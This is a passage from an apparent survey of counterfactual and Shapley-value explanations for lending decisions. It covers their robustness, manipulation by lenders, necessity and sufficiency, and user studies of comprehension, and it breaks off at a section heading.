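Kostrzewa and Zięba tested six such methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets. They held each counterfactual fixed and checked whether it still worked on 200 changed versions of the neural network, covering eight kinds of change. No ranking of the methods held across all eight kinds. One method came with a guarantee against small random changes to the parameters. On a breast cancer dataset, 94 percent of its counterfactuals survived such changes, but only 11 percent survived when the researchers retrained the network from a new random starting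 point. The guarantee was correct but covered the mildest kind of change. Those changes altered under 1 percent of the network's predictions, compared with almost 5 percent for retraining on resampled data.

The most consistent method, RobX, tries random variations on a candidate file and checks that the current model consistently approves them. If it doesn't, RobX moves the candidate file towards a real person's file that passes this check. At least 99.4 percent of its counterfactuals survived every kind of model change on every dataset, but they generally required larger changes from the person. On home-equity credit data, a stricter setting increased the average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without making the advice noticeably more robust.

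Kostrzewa and Zięba also show that a robustness score can make a method look better than it is. On wine-quality data, 93 percent of one method's working counterfactuals still worked after the model was updated. But more than a quarter of its suggestions hadn't worked even on the original model, so only 68 percent of requests produced a counterfactual that worked both before and after the update. The experiments used small networks and artificial updates, so these figures are a poor guide to how long a real bank's advice would stay valid.

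Sometimes advice stops working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses a model to choose software engineers for interviews. The model favors applicants with a master's degree and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. People learn from studying for a degree, so it should remain a good sign of skill even if many applicants follow the advice to get one. But GitHub activity is mostly an effect of skill, and people can fake it with tools that post updates automatically. If many do so, a retrained model will stop favoring it, and applicants who followed the advice will be rejected.

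König and colleagues compared ordinary counterfactuals, the kind of causal recourse Karimi and colleagues propose, and a method that recommends only actions likely to make the person better qualified. Acting on recommendations from the first two often invalidated them in this way, while those from the third stayed valid across a wide range of simulated settings. Repaying her debt probably makes Ana a safer borrower. Moving the debt to a relative who doesn't report to credit agencies lowers the recorded figure just as much but changes little else.

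The law could instead make the lender bear the risk. According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would solve Ana's problem more simply than any algorithm. The main difficulty, as the GitHub example suggests, is that lenders would have to honour promises to people who had improved only their figures. Lenders would probably respond by promising less or setting deadlines.

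### Assumptions shared with principal reasons

A counterfactual and an American denial notice both mention only a few features. Barocas and colleagues argue that both therefore rely on four easily overlooked assumptions.

One is that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or changing jobs, and a new job would also reset the applicant's length of employment. If the lender counts length of employment but doesn't mention it, an applicant who changes jobs could be refused again. Ana faces the same risk. If she cuts her debt to 15 but misses another payment, she will score 45. The counterfactual holds only if everything else stays the same, but the lender never told her what "everything else" included. Causal models help with side effects the lender can foresee, but the lender can't foresee how each applicant will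 try to earn more.

The idea that the distribution of the data puts features on a common scale is also an assumption. The example of the two lenders with different customers shows how arbitrary this can be for counterfactuals. The objection seems weaker for principal reasons if the lender uses a points table, because points already measure every factor in the same unit. However, they measure importance to the lender's score, not the effort a change would take.

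Both kinds of explanation also treat the credit decision as if it were separate from the rest of a person's life. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance shouldn't turn it down to improve their length of employment. The lender could ask applicants about their plans and preferences, but it would then have to collect far more private information to respect their autonomy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. People do give lawyers private information in exchange for advice that fits their situation, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests and lenders generally don't.

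The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, has only two outcomes, and is monotonic, meaning that moving a feature in the recommended direction never makes things worse. Suppose a model favours people who have spent two to four years in their job over those who have stayed longer. Someone who overshoots the target could end up worse off, and a denial notice that doesn't say which direction to move in is even less help. A lender can avoid the overshooting problem by building a monotonic model. Loans with different interest rates are harder to deal with, because the changes that lead to an expensive loan may not lead towards a cheap one.

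Most of these objections apply to explanations used as advice. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs the explanation to accurately describe the model used in that decision, but she doesn't need the model to stay the same or the change to be easy to make. Barocas and colleagues themselves distinguish principal reasons, which mainly justify a decision, from counterfactuals, which mainly guide the next attempt.

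They propose that lenders should at least disclose how they generate their explanations. This would take little effort, and Ana would learn that "nearest" was relative to other customers. They also suggest exploring a legal duty for lenders to explain decisions in the applicant's best interests, and studying what people do after a refusal.

### Implausible, unstable and manipulated counterfactuals

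An altered file can get the desired decision from the model and still describe someone who could not exist, such as a student with a grade average of −1.6. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark of 14 counterfactual methods on 18 datasets, therefore measures how realistic the altered files are, separately from how much they differ from the originals and whether the decision changes.

One solution is to tell the software which changes are allowed. *PACE* (2026) did this with hand-written constraints on one dataset. The average distance from its counterfactuals to the five most similar real cases was 0.35, compared with 0.94 for an unconstrained search. But random search under the same constraints did equally well when few changes were permitted, so most of the improvement came from the constraints. For a lender, this suggests that asking a loan officer what applicants can change may help more than using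 a more sophisticated algorithm. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) instead trains the model so that its counterfactuals become more plausible and easier to act on.

Realistic counterfactuals can still be unstable. Suppose two applicants to the second lender in the earlier table each have an income of 40 and one missed payment. One has a debt of 15.9, and the nearest change is to cut it to 15. The other has a debt of 16, and the nearest change is to raise the income to 52. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) shows that, under weak conditions, such jumps occur only where two changes are equally near. Few people are exactly at such a point, but many may be close enough that a small difference in their file gives them very different advice.

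A dishonest lender can exploit this instability. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on searches that proceed in small steps. The researchers trained neural networks so that a search from a man's real file found a large change, while a search from a slightly altered file found a much smaller one. In their loan example, changing the man's age by half a year was enough. An auditor who ran the search on real files would find that men and women needed similar changes, but the lender could alter the men's files before searching and advise them to make smaller changes.

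On German loan data, the trick roughly halved the changes the favoured group needed. On data about crime in American communities, it cut them by a factor of 2 to 20, depending on the search method. The manipulated networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. Adding random noise to the starting point largely removed the advantage in one test, but the network's accuracy was about 75 percent with this defence and 81 percent without it. Smaller networks were also harder to manipulate, but they were less accurate.

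The attack assumes that the lender knows which search the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues tested it only on neural networks. An exhaustive search, which is easy with three features but often impractical with a hundred, would defeat the attack. Comparing approval rates for men and women might not reveal the discrimination, because it is in the lender's advice. An auditor would do better to collect the letters the lender sent and compare what the lender told men and women to change.

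## When attribution and counterfactuals disagree about one decision

Suppose Ana's lender explains Ben's score as it explained hers, by comparing it with the typical approved applicant's score of 70. Ben scored 30, and the explanation divides the 40-point gap into −10 for his income, −22.5 for his debt and −7.5 for his missed payment. Ana's missed payment also got −7.5. Without it, she would have scored 50 and got the loan, but Ben would have scored 40 without his and still been refused.

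The numbers are correct. An attribution measures how far the missed payment moved the score, regardless of the lender's threshold. A counterfactual shows whether the score would have crossed that threshold without the missed payment, changing the decision.

An obvious remedy is to compute Shapley values for the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and an approval as 0. Each of Ana's three factors then gets a third of the refusal. Ben's debt gets two thirds, and his income and missed payment get a sixth each. These shares do distinguish the two applicants, but they still don't tell Ana how much she would have to change. Suppose the lender had used a higher threshold:

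| Threshold | Share of each factor in Ana's refusal | Factors she must bring to the typical approved applicant's level |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1/3 | Any one |
| 60 | 1/3 | Any two |
| 70 | 1/3 | All three |

### Three constructed examples

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use three small invented rules to show how attributions can mislead people about decisions. Each rule computes a score from three yes/no features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, which all equal 1 in the case to be explained. The system acts (for instance, refuses a loan) if the score is at least 1. Setting a feature to 0 removes it.

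The first rule is **score = A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃**, which gives 22. Adding the features in each possible order has these effects on the score:

| Order | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **6** | **6** | **10** |

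A₃ has the largest share but can never affect the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is present, the score is already at least 1 without A₃. If both are absent, A₃ adds nothing.

Computing the shares for the decision corrects this, giving 0.5 to A₁, 0.5 to A₂ and 0 to A₃. But a second rule, **score = A₁A₂**, produces exactly the same shares:

| Rule | When the system acts | Shares in the decision | What reverses the decision |
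|---|---|---|---|
| First | A₁ or A₂ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing A₁ and A₂ together |
| Second | A₁ and A₂ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing either one |

Under the first rule, all the credit goes to whichever of A₁ and A₂ comes earlier in the order, and under the second, to whichever comes later. Each feature comes earlier in half the orders, so on average it gets half the credit under both rules. This is also why Ana's shares are the same with thresholds of 50 and 70.

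Sarpong and Commey use the same product of two features to show how much the result depends on the baseline. If A₁ is already 1 in the baseline and A₂ is 0, A₁ gets no share, although removing it would reverse the decision. A counterfactual search that used the same replacement values would also miss A₁.

The third rule is **score = A₁ + A₂ − 2A₁A₂ − A₁A₃ − A₂A₃ + 3A₁A₂A₃**. The system acts only when A₁ is present alone, A₂ is present alone, or all three are present.

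| Order | A₁ | A₂ | A₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃ | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| A₁, A₃, A₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A₂, A₁, A₃ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| A₂, A₃, A₁ | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A₃, A₁, A₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A₃, A₂, A₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Shapley value** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0** |

The effects of A₃ cancel out, so its share is zero. But removing A₃ from the actual case leaves a pair, which reverses the decision. Removing A₁ or A₂ does the same, so there are three counterfactual explanations with one feature each.

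Few lenders would want a rule like this, and a monotonic model, such as the one Ana's lender uses, prevents it. If a factor can only count against an applicant, its effects can't cancel, so any factor whose removal would reverse the refusal gets a positive share in it. Monotonicity doesn't help with the first two rules. People do read a zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

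### Loans, adverts and donations

To look for these patterns in real data, Fernández-Loría and colleagues took 71,938 three-year loans at 13 percent interest from Lending Club, a platform for loans between individuals. They trained a logistic regression with twelve features on 70 percent of the loans and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeds 23 percent. (Lending Club had in fact issued all of these loans.)

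SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refused applications. The counterfactual explanations, which used average values as replacements, differed much more between applications. Loan 1 had six explanations and Loan 4 had fifteen, but the only one they shared was that the loan amount was too high. For Loan 4, low income was also enough by itself to explain the refusal. For Loan 1, income appeared in five of the six explanations, but always together with something else, such as a short credit history.

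The researchers then allowed only the loan amount and income to vary for Loan 4. Each got a share of 0.5, and changing either would have reversed the refusal. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant would have had to change both, but the shares stayed at 0.5. The first two constructed rules differ in the same way, but here an ordinary change in a bank's policy produced the difference.

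The counterfactuals were sensitive to the replacement values. The applicant for Loan 1 wanted $28,000, which was $16,122 above the average but only $123 more than a regression on approved applicants predicted from the applicant's other features. When such predictions were used as replacement values, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations. The only explanation left was that the applicant's income was $32,568 lower than expected. A lender could therefore truthfully blame either the loan amount or the applicant's income while still using counterfactuals.

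The second case study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 Americans. An imaginary firm wanted to advertise to people over 50, so it targeted users whose predicted probability of being over 50 was above 41.1 percent. One user was 34 but had a predicted probability of 42 percent, based on 64 Likes. The researchers ran SHAP five times, and only Paul McCartney's page ranked in the top three every time. A counterfactual search took a tenth of a second to find five pages, including McCartney's and Elvis Presley's. Removing the user's Like from any one of them would have been enough to avoid the advert.

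SHAP's results varied because the software samples combinations of features. With eight times as many samples, the top three pages stayed the same between runs, but each run took 21 seconds instead of 3. This is a practical reason to prefer counterfactuals when there are thousands of features, but it doesn't show that Shapley values measure the wrong thing. The counterfactuals were short partly because the user was less than one percentage point above the threshold.

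In the third study, Fernández-Loría and colleagues used data from a veterans' charity to simulate a system that chooses which households to ask for donations. The system multiplied the predicted probability that a household would donate by the predicted amount it would give. For one household, the average size of its past gifts appeared in all six counterfactual explanations, yet it had a negative share in the predicted amount. They compare this to their third rule, in which positive and negative effects cancel. The comparison is imperfect because the share describes only the model that predicts the amount, while the counterfactuals describe the final decision.

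### Necessity and sufficiency

Logicians have long distinguished two ways in which a condition can matter. A set of factors is sufficient for a refusal if keeping those factors as they are guarantees the refusal, whatever the other factors are. It is necessary if the refusal would not have happened without it. Suppose each factor can take only two values, the applicant's own and that of the typical approved applicant:

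| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sets that guarantee the refusal | Income + debt + missed payment | Debt + income; debt + missed payment |
| Smallest sets whose replacement reverses it | Income; debt; missed payment | Debt; income + missed payment |

Every set in the upper row shares at least one factor with every set below it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) recounts a proof that anyone who knows all the sets of one kind can work out all the sets of the other. A complete account of what guarantees a refusal therefore contains the same information as a complete account of what would reverse it. In practice, explanations are incomplete because attribution averages over combinations of factors and a counterfactual usually reports only one set or a few.

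Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, turn these ideas into probabilities:

- **Sufficiency** = P(refusal | factor present)
- **Necessity** = P(factor present | refusal)

Mixing Ana's three values with the typical approved applicant's gives eight possible files, and the lender refuses only Ana's own. Four of the eight include the missed payment, so its sufficiency for refusal is 1/4. Its necessity is 1, because the only refused file includes it. With Ben's values, the lender refuses three of the eight files. It refuses two of the four that include the missed payment, so the sufficiency is 1/2. Two of the three refused files include the missed payment, so its necessity is 2/3. The missed payment is therefore more sufficient for Ben's refusal and more necessary for Ana's, but its attribution is −7.5 in both cases, which shows neither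 difference.

Watson and colleagues prove that a factor's Shapley value measures how much the factor adds, on average, to the sufficiency of the factors already present. They describe a counterfactual as the smallest change that is sufficient for the opposite decision. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) associates counterfactuals with necessity. The two descriptions are compatible, because if removing the missed payment is sufficient to get Ana approved, then the missed payment was necessary for her refusal.

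Mothilal and colleagues also tested whether the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest are necessary or sufficient. They took 200 cases from each of three datasets on income and credit, and used software to search for counterfactuals that changed only one of the top three features. On German credit data, the search succeeded less than half the time for each feature, and often less than 30 percent of the time. Changing the features outside the top three worked almost every time, but the comparison is uneven because the software could then change seventeen of the dataset's twenty features.

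On the German and income data, the software found counterfactuals almost as easily when it had to keep a top-ranked feature fixed as when it could change any feature, so no single top-ranked feature was close to sufficient for the decision. But higher-ranked features were generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, so the rankings contained some information about what would change a decision.

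### Attempts to combine the methods

Mothilal and colleagues connect the two approaches by deriving importance scores from counterfactuals. They generate several counterfactuals for each case and score a feature by how often it changes across them. On the German data, the scores from one counterfactual method had a correlation below 0.25 with those from LIME or SHAP. In 98 percent of cases, that method's top two features were the number of existing loans and the number of dependants, which ranked only 13th and 18th under LIME.

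This disagreement can affect whether a model looks fair. In a model with 222 features that predicted hospital admissions, LIME on average gave most weight to patients' complaints, but counterfactuals showed that changing demographic features could also alter predictions. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that people should consult both kinds of explanation. *FLEX* (2025) extends the counting approach to groups of similar cases, so a lender can see whether a feature matters only for some applicants.

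Watson and colleagues object that Mothilal and colleagues treat features as independent. Their method, LENS, looks for the smallest sets of factors whose sufficiency passes a chosen level, then reports how many of the routes to the decision those sets cover. On German credit data, for each set size from one to nine features, the best LENS set had higher sufficiency than the same number of top SHAP features. This is unsurprising because LENS searches for sufficiency and SHAP doesn't. LENS also has to check every combination of features, which is impractical when there are many features. To use it on emails, Watson and colleagues first reduced each email to about ten parts, such as the sender and the subject line.

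*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* instead lets the user decide how much each property should count. It looks for a small set S that minimises

**α × |f(x) − f(S kept)| + (1 − α) × |f(S removed) − f(baseline)|**

Here f is the model's output, averaged over replacement values for any missing inputs. The first term is small if S alone nearly reproduces the output, and the second is small if removing S brings the output back to the baseline. With α = 1 the search optimizes only for sufficiency, and with α = 0 only for necessity.

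*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) keeps the Shapley calculation but uses counterfactuals as the baseline. It compares a refused applicant with the 100 most similar approved applicants and adds the direction in which each factor should move. The paper tests this on home-equity, Lending Club and wine-quality data with simulated users rather than real ones, assuming that people would change only the top factors. More often than not, the simulated users could reverse the decision with less effort than when the explanations used ordinary SHAP baselines.

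For Ana, the baseline could be three approved versions of her file, each with one change: an income of 60, a debt of 15 or no missed payment. Each factor would then get −3.3. The shares add up to the ten points she was short, which is more relevant to her than the 30-point gap to a typical approved applicant. But she could easily take three equal shares to mean that she has to fix all three problems, when fixing any one would be enough.

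*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* proves that such combinations also have a mathematical limit. For some models, no attribution method can both always point towards a change that works and vary smoothly from one applicant to the next.

### The case for attribution

Fernández-Loría and colleagues say that their results are "not an indictment" of attribution methods, which are designed to explain scores. The score itself often matters. If a lender also uses it to set the interest rate, the missed payment could raise Ben's rate even if it doesn't decide whether he gets the loan. A developer looking for errors in a model also needs to know what affects the score, even in cases far from the threshold.

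Attributions also include factors that could almost have changed the decision. A third applicant has an income of 48, a debt of 14 and three missed payments, and she scores 45. Raising her income to 60 would get her the loan, and so would removing the missed payments. Reducing her debt to 10 would leave her at 49, one point short. Debt therefore appears in none of her counterfactual sets, because either of the other changes is enough without it. Its Shapley value is −4. She would want to know about it if she planned to apply to a lender with a slightly lower threshold.

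Attribution also has the advantage of giving one answer per decision, while the number of counterfactuals can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows that ten counterfactual algorithms gave very different explanations for one refused credit application. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) traces such differences to the many ways of defining a minimal change, which give a lender considerable freedom to choose the explanation it likes.

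Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a lender can rank its counterfactuals and show only the most relevant one, and that a simple answer is no advantage if it doesn't explain the decision. The reply is fair, but it lets the lender choose the ranking. Attribution's advantage of giving a single answer is also smaller than it looks, because that answer changes with the method and the baseline.

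The two approaches sometimes agree. *GradCFA* (2026), a method that produces both kinds of explanation, gave the same top feature as SHAP on three datasets, including one on credit approvals. Agreement on the top feature is easiest when one feature dominates, as the loan grade did in Mothilal and colleagues' Lending Club data.

### Factor lists from each method

A lender could use any of these methods to write a short factor list for Ana and Ben:

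| How the lender picks the factors | Ana's list | Ben's list |
|---|---|---|
| Two largest Shapley shares in the score | Debt, income | Debt, income |
| Nearest counterfactual | Debt | Debt |
| All counterfactual sets, names only | Income, debt, missed payment | Income, debt, missed payment |
| All counterfactual sets, with the groups shown | Income, or debt, or missed payment | Debt, or income and missed payment together |

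The Shapley list leaves out the missed payment because it has the smallest share. But if the payment isn't Ana's, it is the only factor she could dispute to win the loan. The nearest counterfactuals, calculated with the first lender's spreads from the earlier example, also leave it out. They do distinguish Ana from Ben, but only if the lender states the amounts, since she must cut her debt by 5 and he must cut his by 15.

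Only the list that shows the groups lets Ana see that a successful dispute would be enough and Ben see that it wouldn't. It needs no numbers and would easily fit on a denial notice, but it gets unwieldy with more features. For Loan 4, the lender would have to print fifteen alternatives or decide which ones to leave out.

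## Do explanations help people predict the system?

Ana could work out from a grouped list of factors that winning her dispute would get her the loan. Whether real readers would work this out is a question for experiments, and researchers mostly use one of these tests:

- **Comprehension questions:** participants read an explanation and judge whether certain statements follow from it.
- **Forward simulation:** participants see a new case and predict what the system will decide.
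- **Counterfactual simulation:** participants see a case, the system's decision and an explanation. The researcher then changes the case, and participants predict the new decision.

### What each test can show

Comprehension questions can show whether readers understand what an explanation contains and whether they read things into it that aren't there. But someone can answer them all correctly and still be unable to predict any of the system's decisions. For example, Ana might know that her lender counted debt but have no idea what it would decide about Ben.

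Forward simulation tests whether people have learned something that carries over to other cases, but it doesn't show how they reached their predictions. Someone who believes that Ana's lender refuses everybody with a missed payment would be right about both Ana and Ben, even if the lender's actual rule is different. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment on feature attributions, therefore treats prediction as only one component of understanding.

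Counterfactual simulation, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses to test explanations of language models, comes closest to Ana's own problem. Suppose participants know that she scored 40 and that the lender approves at 50. Each of them also gets one explanation: the bare factor list, her Shapley shares (−10 for income, −12.5 for debt, −7.5 for the missed payment), or the counterfactual that a debt of 15 would have got her the loan. They could then reasonably predict the following:

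| Change to Ana's file | Lender's decision | From the factor list | From the Shapley shares | From the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt of 12 | Approve | Can't tell | Approve | Approve |
| Income of 50 | Refuse | Can't tell | Refuse | Can't tell |
| No missed payment | Approve | Can't tell | Refuse (wrong) | Can't tell |

The Shapley column is for readers who also know the typical approved applicant's file and scale the shares in proportion. The missed payment's share is 7.5 points instead of ten, so removing it would seem to leave Ana at 47.5. A correctly calculated attribution can therefore lead a sensible reader to a wrong prediction. The counterfactual lets readers predict only the first row, and only if they assume that less debt never hurts an application.

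A high score for predicting a system's decisions means little without a comparison. Most people would guess without any explanation that having less debt helps a loan application, and if a lender refuses 80 percent of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 80 percent of the time. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured participants' accuracy before and after they saw explanations and took the difference as the effect. In its forward test, participants saw explanations only while learning and had to predict new cases without them. This is sensible, because an explanation shown during the test can reveal the answer.

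Many researchers also ask people how well they think they understand a system. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, calls this subjective understanding and distinguishes it from the objective understanding that simulation tests measure.

### Reading too much into an explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They recruited 200 crowd workers in the UK, 79 percent of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw predictions of whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease. About half saw predictions from a logistic regression and the rest from a decision tree, a flow chart of simple checks. The researchers chose these models because they could explain them with complete accuracy, so any misunderstanding came from the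 reader.

Each participant saw four kinds of explanation, each about a different person and disease. For every explanation, they judged two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation settled one of the statements but not the other. For the statement it did settle, participants answered correctly at these rates:

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Decision surface (a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary) | 85% |
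| Feature importance (a bar chart) | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself (its equation or flow chart) | 50% |

Participants did much worse on the other statement. They did best with counterfactuals, where 39 percent recognised that the explanation didn't determine the answer. Xuan and colleagues' regression implies roughly 20 percent for the importance chart. Most readers of the chart believed it contained an answer, and confusion alone doesn't explain this, because random guessing among three answers would have given 33 percent.

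That chart was very close to a ranked factor list. It was global and ranked features by importance, but it was unsigned, so it didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk. Participants still judged whether increasing someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, probably by relying on what they already knew about the disease. Such guesses are often right about the model, but readers don't realise they are guessing and would do the same with a feature whose direction is unclear, such as the age of a car.

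People who wrongly thought the importance chart was enough to answer the question were more confident than those who saw that it wasn't. The same was true when the explanation was the model itself, but the difference wasn't significant for decision surfaces or counterfactuals. Participants who better understood what the explanations contained were no better at noticing what was missing.

The common mistake with counterfactuals was to draw conclusions about which features mattered most. Participants read that a person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 30, then judged whether these two features were the most influential of the seven, which can't be determined from the counterfactual. Ana could make the same mistake if her lender mentioned only her debt. A lender with the same formula but different customers might have mentioned her income.

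The scores for counterfactuals should be interpreted with some caution. One statement was that lowering the body mass index to 30 would by itself have changed the result, and the researchers counted "false" as correct. That answer follows only if the reader assumes that the counterfactual was the smallest change that would work. A careful reader who didn't assume this would have chosen "cannot infer" and been marked wrong, so 53 percent may be too low. The 39 percent may be too high. Participants were least satisfied with the level of detail in counterfactuals, and some may have answered "cannot infer" because they had learned so little rather than because they understood the explanation's limits. The statements also differed between explanations, so small differences in scores are hard to interpret.

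Adding signs to an importance chart doesn't stop people from over-reading it. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, ran two experiments with 546 participants in total, on a model that predicted house prices in Boston. They compared three ways of drawing SHAP values:

- **Bar chart:** one bar per feature, pointing left or right.
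- **Waterfall plot:** the same bars laid end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for this house.
- **Force plot:** all the bars packed into a single line, with increases and decreases pushing against each other.

Participants did equally well with bar charts and waterfall plots, even on questions about how shares add up, which waterfall plots are designed to show. They did worse with force plots, at least in the first experiment. Collaris and colleagues tentatively recommend the plain bar chart.

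Some of their questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, and 91 percent of participants expected the price to rise or fall. SHAP values don't provide this information, as the earlier example of two lenders and a small raise showed. Collaris and colleagues suspect that participants relied on common sense, such as the assumption that more crime must lower house prices. Participants who knew more about AI found the charts more informative but answered slightly less accurately. Every participant saw charts, so the study shows which chart people read best, but not whether any of them helps people predict a model.

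### Learning to predict new cases

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, did run a forward simulation test. They simulated an app that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It used five features: the units of alcohol the person had drunk, how long they had been drinking, their weight, their gender, and whether their stomach was full. The 127 participants predicted the app's verdict on 40 people. After each prediction they saw the correct answer, along with one of these texts:

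- **Counterfactual:** John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
- **Causal:** John was over the limit because he drank 4 units.
- **Control:** John was over the limit.

Participants then predicted the verdict on 40 new people, without feedback or explanations. Over both phases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6 percent of the time, the causal group 61.4 percent and the control group 59.0 percent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. That difference is about two extra correct predictions in 40, on a task where random guessing would get about 20 right. The gap was similar after the explanations stopped.

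The kind of feature made a bigger difference than the kind of explanation. In the second phase, participants did best when the researchers told them to consider the person's gender, and next best when told to consider whether the person's stomach was full. They improved between the phases only on these two features, and did so whether or not they had seen explanations. Both features have only two values, while weight had 36 in the experiment and drinking time had 60. Warren and colleagues suggest that the number of values may explain the difference. If so, people would learn how a lender treats a past bankruptcy more easily than how it treats income or debt.

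Other simulation tests have given conflicting results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave participants an unusually good chance to learn by letting them edit texts and watch how the model's predictions and explanations changed. When they later predicted the model's output for new texts, they did only slightly better than random guessing, and explanations made no difference. This held even for linear models, which people usually consider easy to interpret. In these models, each word adds or subtracts its own fixed amount, so seeing the amounts for the words in a few texts may reveal little about the words in the next one.

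In *Why not both?* (2023), participants who saw explanations did better on multiple-choice questions about the model, including simulation questions, than those who saw only its predictions. But they were no better at spotting when the model was wrong.

The explanations in some of these experiments might have been too inaccurate to help, so *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* varied how correct its attributions were. Participants predicted the model's output less accurately when the attributions were moderately less correct, but reducing correctness further made little difference. Even with completely correct attributions, only some participants became good at predicting the model. Correct attributions therefore seem to help, but readers also need to be able to turn them into a prediction, and many couldn't.

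### Ranges, single points and house prices

The experiment by Röber and colleagues on counterfactual ranges is useful because it gave the same people different tasks. The 236 participants estimated the prices of Dutch houses with the help of an AI model. One group received no explanation, and the other three received SHAP scores, single-point counterfactuals or counterfactual ranges. A house price has no threshold to cross, so the researchers had to choose a target, and their counterfactuals showed changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by 50,000.

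| Task | What participants saw beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the true price of 20 houses | The house's features, the AI's prediction and any explanation | Only the range group did significantly better than the group without explanations |
| Estimate both the true price and the AI's prediction for 20 houses | The features only, with feedback and any explanation afterwards | No significant differences |
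| Choose whether the AI or they themselves should estimate the price of 30 houses | The features only, with three of the ten hidden in half the trials | The range group chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, but only when all features were visible |

No kind of explanation helped people mimic the model in the middle task, which was the simulation test. The first task measured how well participants estimated the true price, which they could do well by staying close to the AI's prediction, without knowing how the model worked. In the last task, people generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI. The ranges may therefore have helped mainly by persuading people to stay closer to the prediction. The range group's greater willingness to let the AI decide is consistent with this, though the experiment can't confirm it.

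Röber and colleagues go further, writing that their results "clearly show the superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types". Their analysis doesn't support this, because they found no significant differences between the types of explanation. On the first task, the difference from no explanation was statistically significant for ranges and narrowly missed significance for single points (p = 0.079). Showing that ranges are better than single points would require a significant difference between those two groups. The experiment supports the more modest conclusion that ranges helped people estimate prices when they could also see the AI's prediction.

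### Feeling of understanding

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about short stories with the help of a virtual agent that sometimes suggested the wrong answer. The explanations included counterfactuals, feature importance scores, decision trees, similar past cases, and a sentence naming the single most relevant feature. No group answered significantly more accurately or faster than another.

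Participants did rate counterfactuals more highly than no explanation, with average survey scores of 177 and 158 out of 210. These ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how many questions people got right.

Participants in this study never had to predict the agent, so the results don't show that explanations fail to help people predict a system. The researchers also told participants that a different agent was helping with each question, so there was no single system to learn about. They wrote the explanations themselves instead of generating them from a model. The study does show that people can find one kind of explanation clearer without doing any better at the task.

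Warren and colleagues also found that participants rated counterfactuals as more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, although the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The causal explanations scored slightly, but not significantly, below the plain descriptions on both ratings. A lender that chose explanations by customer satisfaction might therefore pick counterfactuals for a reason largely unrelated to what customers learn.

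Giving people more control over explanations doesn't necessarily help them understand the model better. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 64 non-experts. Some participants chose which features the software could change and how much weight each should have, while others used fixed settings or settings that the software varied at random. All three groups understood the model equally well on the objective test. Participants with fixed settings thought they understood it best, while those who chose their own settings reported the most mental effort and frustration.

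### Why the results conflict

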